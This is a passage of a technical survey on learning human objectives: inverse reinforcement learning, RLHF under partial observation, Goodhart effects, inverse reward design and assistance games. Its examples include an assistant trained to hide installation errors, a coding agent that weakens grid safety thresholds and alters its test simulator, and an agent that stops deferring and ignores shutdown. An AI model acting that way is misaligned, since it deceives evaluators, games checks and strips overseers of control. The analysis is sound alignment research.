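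Even a change in probabilities alone can make a learner misjudge an option after it has predicted earlier choices correctly. Suppose a mountain road gets a driver home early half the time and late half the time, while the motorway is always worth 6. The driver values arriving early at 10 and late at 0, so the mountain road averages 5 and they take the motorway. A learner that reversed the values for early and late would also get an average of 5 and predict the same choice. If roadworks end and the mountain road gets the driver home early 90% of the time, its true value rises to 9, but the learner would put it at 1.

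The learner could be wrong by any amount. Let x be the value of arriving early and y the value of arriving late. The old behaviour fixes only x/2 + y/2 = 5, so 0.9x + 0.1y could still be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose any average value for each action, and some reward will produce those values while fitting all the old data. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on outcomes, but not when they depend only on the situation and the action. In that case, though, a reward learnt for "taking the mountain road" would be out of date after the roadworks.

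Observing the same person under varied conditions can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that, for agents with entropy-regularised noise, demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve it. In the park example, the woman might become more impatient, so that γ fell to 0.5. If she wanted only to reach the bakery, it would then be worth only 5 from the corner, and she would switch to the street. If she liked the park itself, entering it would still be worth 9, and she would keep taking that route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified if the demonstration environments differ in the right way.

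Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each source rules out something the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a second environment may be more useful than a second kind of feedback.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how a person's choices depend on their reward, apart from noise of a known form. Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The observed policy is π = p(R), which is one equation with two unknowns. Even a learner that knows the environment perfectly and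 knows what the person would do in every situation cannot solve it, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

The smallest case is a person who always picks a over b.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Predicted choice | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Picks the option with the higher reward | a = 1, b = 0 | a | Provide a |
| Perversity | Picks the option with the lower reward | a = 0, b = 1 | a | Provide b |
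| Habit | Picks a whatever the reward | a = 0, b = 0 | a | Provide whichever is cheaper |

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because all three explanations still fit. If the person also picks b over c and a over c, the rational planner's reward ranks the options a, b, c, the perverse planner's reward ranks them c, b, a, and the habit gains two more entries. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity about parks and bakeries, which new environments can reduce. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could incur.

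Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse planner, which most people would dismiss as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations in the table come close to that minimum. Given a description of the behaviour, a short program can define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and combine it with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Changing two signs turns this pair into the perverse one, and using a planner that ignores the reward gives the habit.

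If a planner p and a reward R describe a person accurately, then −R and a planner that does the opposite of p predict the same behaviour and are almost as simple. An optimiser therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The correct pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person, so describing the behaviour doesn't settle them. Under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, an explanation 100 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about one to 10³⁰.

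Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last part as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined the correct pair. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair. Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version by Armstrong, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it is specific to this measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models.

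### How people manage it anyway

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner needs such assumptions too, and cannot deduce them from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is.

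In the discussion of Armstrong's version, one reader argued that adding a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer the objective. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is evidently not choosing the option they like least. Armstrong answered that it is easy to exclude any particular candidate objective, but that a huge number of others remain, many of them simpler than the true one. The reader replied that a test like this removes whole classes of harmful candidates at once. Neither could show how dangerous the remaining candidates were.

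Another reader proposed requiring the planner to be good at achieving its reward. This excludes habits and most contrived explanations, but someone pointed out in reply that people's actions may be making a terrible future more likely in ways they don't understand. A learner with this rule would then infer that they want that future.

More kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities, but each requires its own assumption. In the a-or-b case, the simplest step is to ask the person which they prefer. If they say a, the perverse explanation holds only if they also misreport their preferences. That is still possible, because speech is behaviour and a perverse planner can produce it. The answer becomes informative once the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is a modest assumption compared with a full theory of human rationality.

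Inconsistent behaviour can also be informative. One reader imagined someone who trades an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, ending up one E poorer. Later, the same person swaps an A for ten Es. They seem to overlook small values, unless they enjoy trading.

Psychology can supply assumptions about the planner. Some researchers build known biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, into the model while inferring the person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends a more general approach, treating many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and thought. Acting out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. Because this approach explains mistakes by a single principle, it may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simplicity cannot resolve. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult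 to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

These replies weaken the practical force of the theorem without refuting it. The theorem concerns a learner that knows nothing about people except what they do, and a system trained on human writing has also read a great many judgements about what people want and when they are being foolish. Such a system could learn to predict those judgements very well. Someone still has to decide that the judgements are the right standard for interpreting behaviour, and more prediction can't make that decision. (Modelling human mistakes well enough to do better than the people who make them is harder still.)

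### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

An evaluator who misses something can create ambiguity even when their values and their reasoning are perfectly clear. Lang and colleagues first work out what ordinary RLHF learns from such a person. Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of events s, meaning its total reward, and let O(s) be what the evaluator sees of it. Because evaluators in this model judge by what they believe happened, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns

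G_obs(s) = the average of G(s′) over the sequences s′ that the evaluator considers possible after seeing O(s),

up to a constant. It then trains a policy to maximise G_obs in place of G.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, an openly reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the installation 0. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave the log empty. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks the two are equally likely, and so values it at −3.

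| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |

Reporting errors is best, but RLHF would train the assistant to hide them, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the learned policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more on average, and it scores higher as a result. The assistant doesn't need to intend to deceive. With these numbers, hiding errors scores higher unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, so moderate suspicion wouldn't prevent it.

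An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the other failure, overjustification, in which the policy gets the evaluator to underestimate its work less but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant whose successful installations normally leave no trace in the log. If the evaluator tends to assume that no trace means the assistant skipped the job, RLHF favours printing a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

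They prove that RLHF produces at least one of these failures when it settles on a suboptimal policy. The proof extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond missing observations, because evaluators who see everything so far can be equally misled if they can't predict the consequences.

### When the learner knows what the evaluator saw

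A learner that knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues prove that such a learner can determine the true return function from the feedback, except for a constant and any change G′ that meets two conditions. G′ must leave the evaluator's average judgement of every observation the same, and some assignment of rewards to individual states must be able to produce it. In their notation, G′ lies in ker **B** ∩ im Γ, where the matrix **B** turns returns into the evaluator's average judgements and Γ turns rewards into returns. If the only such change is zero, the learner can recover the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

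This can fail in the installation task, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from feedback. If that average is 6 and the evaluator considers both kinds equally likely, each could be worth 6, or a success could be worth 0 without the arrangement to hide errors and 12 with it. On the second reading, hiding errors has an expected return of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−6) = 3, compared with −2.5 for reporting them. A learner that settled on this reading would hide errors even though it understood the evaluator perfectly.

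In the example with the long log, by contrast, there is no ambiguity. Given its beliefs, the evaluator would miss one possible change to the returns, but no assignment of rewards to individual states could produce that change. The learner can use the way rewards add up over time to rule it out.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four versions of these two tasks. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the learner that accounted for the evaluator's view found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that version too. In another constructed example, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than those ordinary RLHF would choose. Correcting for the evaluator's view is therefore not guaranteed to help when ambiguity remains.

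The learner also has to find out what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But in complex settings people don't hold beliefs about the entire state of the world, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simple option for cases where the observations contain nothing that the AI understands better than the person. During training, designers would show the reward model only what the evaluator saw, so that it doesn't attribute the evaluator's judgement to events they never noticed. Designers could also change the evidence, for example by paying for full observations in some cases or letting evaluators question the system about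 what it did.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People may not yet know what they like, even if their values are settled and their actions are fully visible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that watches such a person and tries to infer the reward they are learning to obtain. For example, a service might recommend films to a viewer who is still trying out genres. It can observe which films the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoyed each one.

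The answer depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that they are a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. The predictor can then find the best choice by assuming at each step that the viewer's most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 + f(T).

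The predictor can't learn the rest of the viewer's preferences, however long it watches. In the proof, a viewer picks the same genre every time and has no regret, whether they enjoy only that genre or all genres equally. The choices are identical in both cases, so any sequence of predictions must be wrong by a fixed amount per step in at least one of them. The preference-or-habit problem therefore arises even without irrationality. It matters when the usual genre is unavailable and the service has to suggest a substitute.

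A viewer who makes mistakes of the right kind reveals much more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a viewer whose estimate of the rewards converges to the truth and who chooses with Boltzmann noise. The predictor counts how often each genre has come up and works backwards:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) ln(p(a)/p(b)),

where p is the share of past choices. If β = 1 and the viewer picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the predictor infers that thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies (ln 2) and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries (ln 3). The viewer's early mistakes distort these shares, but their influence fades. If the viewer's own cumulative error grows like √T, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step tends to zero. The bound is loose for options that the viewer rarely picks, and it starts only after they have tried every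 option at least once.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann noise doesn't capture people's actual limitations, and their method uses a known β. They also leave open whether a predictor can match the noisy viewer's choice probabilities by a stricter measure of error. Their positive result and the advantage of noisy comparisons over perfect ones both arise because mistakes carry information about second and third choices. The learner can use that information only if it is right about how people make mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

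### Are there true values to recover?

All of this assumes that a true objective T exists and only has to be found. One objection is that people have no such objective. On this view, a person is a physical system that behaves like an agent with goals only approximately and only under some conditions. To extract values from it, someone has to decide which parts of the system count as the person, which circumstances to observe it in, how to resolve its inconsistencies, and how to extend the result to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions produce different values, and no further fact about the person shows which decisions are correct.

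Armstrong gives an example in which the agent's complete program is known. The agent presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider operates the switch again, and so on. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change its tastes. A reader suggested checking whether the switch damages the agent's chances of survival, as biologists might, but that would help only if damage to an organism shows that its new preferences are not its own.

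Defenders of the usual picture can reply that difficulty in extracting values doesn't show that there are none. No model of a person as an agent with goals will fit perfectly, but some may fit well enough to be useful. A better answer is that the results in this section already assume that T exists, that it stays fixed, and often that the data are unlimited. These assumptions favour the learner, which makes the impossibility results stronger. If a learner can't always recover a single well-defined T, it won't have an easier time when there are several candidates and no fact makes one of them correct. The negative results therefore hold even if the objection is right, though the objection changes what success would mean.

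Success could then mean finding actions that are good on every reasonable account of what a person wants. In the maintenance example, any weight above 1 on the reserve led to the same advice, to stop before selling it. If all reasonable accounts of the manager's values put the weight between 2 and 5, the agent does not need a single true weight. If they range from 0.5 to 3, whether to sell depends on which account the agent uses, and observing the manager for longer may never settle the question. The manager would have to decide what they want, or the agent would have to find an action that is acceptable on every account.

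## How should an optimiser act when it knows its objective is incomplete?

An agent that knows its instructions leave something out can maximise the proxy it was given anyway, hold back, work out what its principal probably meant, or ask. The best choice depends on what it believes is missing and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Maximising a proxy that leaves things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility T and a cost function C both rise with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

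Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. The theorem concerns the set of states that C allows and where T is at least some chosen level, ignoring the attributes' lower limits. If this set is compact (closed and bounded), moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that C rules out or where T is below the chosen level. They prove that the set is compact for every level if and only if optimising an incomplete proxy always eventually drives T below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under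 some further assumptions, the set is compact for every level if each attribute adds less and less to T per unit of resources as it grows.

A service that recommends content illustrates the model. Its full objective, T, is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, so T is about 14.1. If the service started with 4 of each attribute, T would have fallen from 16. The highest possible T is 20, with 5 of each attribute.

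Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the loss also requires an omitted attribute that can fall a long way. If the attribute soon reaches its minimum, the robot may stop with T higher than at the start. It is too strong because it excludes every T that has a worst possible value, and a proxy can clearly mislead people even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that a robot that settles on a final state leaves T below its starting value.

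The maintenance reserve example meets Neth's condition but not compactness. If we ignore the lowest values, y could keep growing while x shrank, and T = x + 3y would rise without limit. Compactness guarantees that every incomplete proxy does harm, but a proxy that included only the reserve would work well for this manager. Actual Balance holds because T starts at 14 and cannot exceed 12 once the reserve is gone. If the reserve had started at 3, T would have started at 11, and selling everything would have left the manager slightly better off, though well short of the 18 available from filling the capacity and keeping the reserve.

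Neth's results describe only where optimisation ends. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens along the way, using randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, T rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy became stronger. They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and T and P each increase in a fixed direction. If the two directions are less than a right angle apart, heading straight for higher P also raises T. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower T. The factory agent makes such a turn at x = 8, where it reaches the capacity limit.

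### When high scores come from errors

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still contain random errors. Let X = P − T be the amount by which the proxy P overstates the true value T (the gap with its sign reversed). Suppose X is independent of T, and an optimiser picks at random among the options whose proxy score is above some threshold. The effect of raising the threshold depends on the tails of the distributions of X and T, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

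If true value and error are independent and both standard normal, a score of 10 could consist of 5 units of value and 5 of error, or of no value and 10 units of error. The probability density is proportional to e⁻²⁵ for the even split and e⁻⁵⁰ for the other, so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. Options with high scores therefore usually have high true value too.

Heavier tails reverse this. If the densities of true value and error are both proportional to e^(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come entirely from one source as to split evenly. Such an option is nearly all value or nearly all error, and if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, it is nearly always error. In that case, as the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to the average over all options. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected true value keeps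 rising as long as better options exist.

An optimiser that knew its errors were independent and light-tailed could therefore select as hard as it liked. Without independence, a more accurate proxy can produce a worse result. Suppose T is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2, so that the expected true value is always a fifth of the score. Now suppose the proxy becomes perfectly accurate whenever T is below −1 or above 1, and stays the same in between. Very high scores will then come almost entirely from errors about options with T between −1 and 1, so the expected true value can't rise much above 1.

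Independence is also least plausible where a powerful optimiser is likely to search. For example, smiling faces are a fair sign of happy people in ordinary life, but not in a world that someone has filled with smiling dolls.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

Falling back to an average outcome does little harm if the optimiser can bring about only ordinary outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that can do far more. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and people would probably find the result worthless. The paper sets a threshold V† between the values of these two outcomes and calls any outcome below it a catastrophe.

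Its main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. For the agent's expected true value to reach V†, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about T:

I(T; P) ≥ (1/a) × D(V† ‖ v).

Here v is slightly above the expected value of maximising a reward function unrelated to T. A capable agent that tried to bring about a particular outcome would have some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest such chance for any outcome. D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far apart the probabilities p and q are. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, D(V† ‖ v) is about 2.3, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

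The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, because the agent will then choose whichever reachable outcome scores highest. So the proxy has to rank safe outcomes above unsafe ones across many contingencies.

One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but could not list every other way of gaming the reward. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a sufficient contingency plan might have to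 cover millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate is questionable, because the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough. The number is extremely large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among everything the agent might do, or if each is very unlikely to be achievable.

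The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one blackout was terrible would know nothing more about a nearly identical one. In an extension, the paper groups outcomes that share a value and argues that the factor 1/a stays large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if the agent could almost always reach some member of a large group, the factor would shrink towards 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how much structure people's preferences have and how much of it the agent can use.

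### Holding back

Some precautions work even if the agent doesn't know what its proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that has to leave every omitted attribute as it found it. With a suitable proxy, any gain in P is then an equal gain in T. A factory agent under this rule would stop at x = 8, where T is 20, without knowing the weight on the reserve. If the reserve turned out to be worthless, the rule would reduce output by 4 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that applying the rule to a large and unknown set of attributes will remain a challenge.

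Another precaution is to optimise less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves what it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised with some limited strength, does better than any policy chosen without information, as long as the best of those policies sometimes differ in value. The limit is a penalty for moving away from a safe default. Similarly, developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline in T. Any such guarantee needs some limit on how far T can differ from P, since otherwise even the first step could do harm.

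A person can also change the proxy while the robot is acting. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person could react, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. The person can then get steady improvement by always naming the attributes that currently add the most to T per unit of resources. If the person instead names the most and the least valuable attributes at each stage, and the robot leaves the others alone, the process converges on the best possible state.

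Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on T, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead stopping when things seem to be getting worse, looking for a better proxy and trying again. This requires knowing only whether T is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed and events unrelated to the agent also change T.

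### What an agent can infer from Goodhart's law

An agent could also reason for itself about the gap between its proxy and the true objective. P(π) and E(π) are the expected proxy and gap under a policy π. Armstrong showed that if the agent considers every E exactly as likely as −E, the gaps cancel out and the agent maximises P.

Now suppose the agent learns that maximising the proxy would do harm, in the sense that the best policy for the proxy, π_P, is worse than some default policy π₀:

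P(π_P) + E(π_P) < P(π₀) + E(π₀).

Rearranging gives

E(π₀) − E(π_P) > P(π_P) − P(π₀).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because π_P has the highest proxy value of any policy. So if a gap E satisfies the inequality, its mirror image −E does not, which breaks the symmetry. Every gap that remains possible satisfies the inequality, so their average does too. The agent therefore expects the default to be better than π_P and will not choose π_P. A more capable agent faces a tighter restriction, because it can raise P further above its default value.

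Readers of Armstrong's essay objected that this knowledge gives the agent little information unless the gap has some structure. The inequality compares only two policies, and if E can be any function, the agent can choose another policy that is almost the same as π_P. Suppose the default in the factory is the starting point, with x = 2, and the agent's beliefs about the gap at each option are independent normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. When the agent learns that selling the whole reserve is worse than the default, its estimate of T rises from 2 to 8.6 for the default and falls from 12 to 5.4 for selling the whole reserve. But its estimate for selling all but a tenth of a unit is still 11.9, so it chooses that option.

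We could also assume that every policy with a very high proxy score does harm. One reader suspected this might only be a complicated way of describing an agent that stops once its score is good enough. A more useful assumption would be that similar policies have similar gaps between the proxy and the true objective, or that the gap concerns particular kinds of things, such as stocks that somebody has chosen to keep.

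One possible source of such assumptions is that people are already much better off than they would be in a randomly arranged world, so drastic changes are more likely to harm than to help. Neth defends Actual Balance similarly, on the grounds that there is usually some reason for the way things are. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points to social norms. Economists and legal scholars have long studied contracts that don't cover every situation. People working under such contracts count it against an action if their community considers it wrong, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A new employee told to raise output would probably hesitate before selling the maintenance reserve, and the paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools that let them do the same.

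### Keep, sell or ask

Suppose the factory agent has reached x = 8 with 4 units in reserve. It assigns probability q to the reserve having a weight of 3 and probability 1 − q to it having a weight of 0.

| Action | T if the weight is 3 | T if the weight is 0 | Expected T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reserve | 20 | 8 | 8 + 12q |
| Sell it | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 20 | 12 | 12 + 8q |

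If the agent doesn't ask the manager, it should keep the reserve when 8 + 12q is more than 12, or when q is above 1/3. At q = 0.25, keeping the reserve is worth 11 and selling it is worth 12, so the agent should sell. If it can ask first and the manager answers correctly, the expected value rises from 12 to 14. The agent should therefore ask if doing so reduces output by less than 2 units.

The gain from asking is 8q when q is below 1/3 and 4(1 − q) when it is above. It peaks at about 2.7 when q is exactly 1/3, where the agent has no preference between keeping and selling, and falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. The gain also depends on how often the manager is right. If the manager is right 80% of the time, asking at q = 0.25 raises the expected value only to 13. If the manager is right only 60% of the time, asking at the same q gains nothing, because even the answer that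 the reserve matters would raise q only to 1/3.

An agent that can't ask and maximises expected value behaves as though it were certain that the weight was 3q. At q = 0.25 that is 0.75, which is less than the weight of 1 on output, so the agent sells the reserve. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the agent can learn more before acting or if it dislikes risk. The table also leaves out one advantage of keeping the reserve, which is that the agent can still sell it later.

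### Treating the instruction as evidence

The agent needs a way to arrive at q. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence elsewhere.

The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it would produce good behaviour, as judged by T, in the environment M they had in mind:

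Pr(P | T, M) = exp(β V(P, T, M)) / Z(T, M).

V is the true value of the behaviour that P would produce in M, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z is the sum of exp(βV) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(T | P, M) ∝ Pr(T) × exp(β V(P, T, M)) / Z(T, M).

The same instruction can justify different actions, depending on what the manager had in mind. Suppose the factory agent starts with q = 0.5 and the manager could have said either "raise x" or "raise x + 3y". If the manager was thinking only of using up the spare capacity, both instructions lead to x = 8 and y = 4, so the manager had no reason to prefer either. The agent therefore leaves q at 0.5 and keeps the reserve. If the manager knew that the capacity would run out, "raise x" leads to the sale and "raise x + 3y" does not. With β = 0.25, a manager who valued the reserve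 would say "raise x" 12% of the time, and one who did not would say it 73% of the time. Hearing "raise x" therefore lowers q to 0.14, and the agent sells.

Calculating Z is hard because it requires working out the behaviour that every possible proxy would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z by sampling proxies. They also try inverse reinforcement learning, treating the behaviour that P produces in M as demonstrations and β as the number of demonstrations.

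*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer pictures maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps are 5% lava, which the designer forgot to penalise. In one version, the robot can detect lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so the robot treats the right weight as unknown. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight across the lava, while one that combines inverse reward design with cautious planning goes around it. In another version, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot heads for the real target, where the two sensors agree.

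The harder versions had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot still avoided lava if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All methods did much worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The robot is cautious because of how it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. They point out that such a planner needs a reference point, and the factory example illustrates this. By the totals in the table, the worst case is 8 for keeping the reserve and 12 for selling it, so a cautious agent would sell. The agent could instead measure the change from the starting point, where T was 14 if the reserve matters and 2 if it doesn't. Keeping the reserve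 then gains 6 in both cases, while selling it loses 2 if the reserve matters and gains 10 if it doesn't, so a cautious agent would keep it. In the researchers' tests, the average behaviour on the original maps worked best as the reference point, but they expect the right choice to vary.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be more useful than caution. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes designers' mistakes are random, though real ones may be systematic.

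### Why an assistant would ask

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses assistance games as a general model of alignment. In these games, a human and a machine share a reward, but only the human knows its parameter. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the machine, for instance by choosing actions that reveal the most about the reward, and the machine has a reason to seek supervision.

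A machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to defer to a human even without a rule requiring obedience. Suppose an action is worth U more than doing nothing, and the machine is unsure of U. Acting is worth the average of U, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine lets the human decide, and the human approves the action only when U is positive, the expected value is the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as either. For the factory agent, selling is worth 4 more than keeping if the reserve is worthless and 8 less if it matters. If the probability q that it matters is 0.25, selling without approval is worth 1 on average and leaving the decision to the manager is worth 3. The difference of 2 is the gain from asking that we found earlier.

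People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell shows that a machine can improve on a person's decisions only if it sometimes departs from their orders. He also studies a machine helping someone who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. If the person uses their choices purely as signals, the pair can learn as efficiently as possible. But if the machine interprets those signals using a different code from the person's, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

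These models assume that the machine acts on its estimate of T. A trained system might recognise that its score differs from T and pursue the score anyway, and it would then have no reason to ask about T.

### When the agent stops asking

An agent in an assistance game defers only while it expects the human's decision to be better informed than its own. Once it has learned everything it believes the human can teach it, it has no reason to defer, even if the human is trying to switch it off. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Little is lost if the agent's estimate of T is correct, because the agent will do what the human wants anyway. But if the estimate is wrong, the human needs to be able to intervene, and the agent has no reason to allow it.

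A wrong prior can cause this even if the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. Suppose the manager weights the reserve at 3, but the agent considers only the weights 0 and 0.5. The agent then values keeping the reserve at no more than 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, so it prefers selling under both weights. It is still uncertain about the weight, but it doesn't ask because no answer it considers possible would change its decision. If the manager objects, the agent concludes that the weight must be 0.5 and still sells. Hadfield-Menell proves a related result for a robot whose model omits something the person cares about. However long the robot observes the person, it continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability.

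One reply is to give every possibility at least a small prior probability. Suppose the agent starts with q at one in a million, and each objection from the manager is four times as likely if the reserve matters as if it doesn't. Ten independent objections would raise q above 1/3. That would save the reserve if the agent's model included it and the agent had not already sold it. But if the manager repeats the same objection ten times, the repetitions may not be independent evidence.

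Some uncertainty about what people want never resolves, so the agent never finishes updating. That doesn't guarantee it will keep deferring to them, because asking is valuable only if the answer could change its decision. If people would give the same answers under two candidate objectives, being unsure which is right gives the agent no reason to ask.

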